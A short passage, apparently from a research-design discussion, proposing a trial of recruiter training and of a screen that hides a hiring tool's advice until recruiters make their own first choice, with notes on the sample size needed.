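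The case for training is stronger for mistakes about individual applicants, because the recruiter can see details that the tool has missed. The trial could measure how much training adds to a better-designed system by giving half of the recruiters in each group a redesigned screen that hides the advice until they have made a first choice. The same 330 people would be enough to measure the average effect of the course and, separately, of the new screen. Finding out whether each works better when combined with the other would take about four times as many people.
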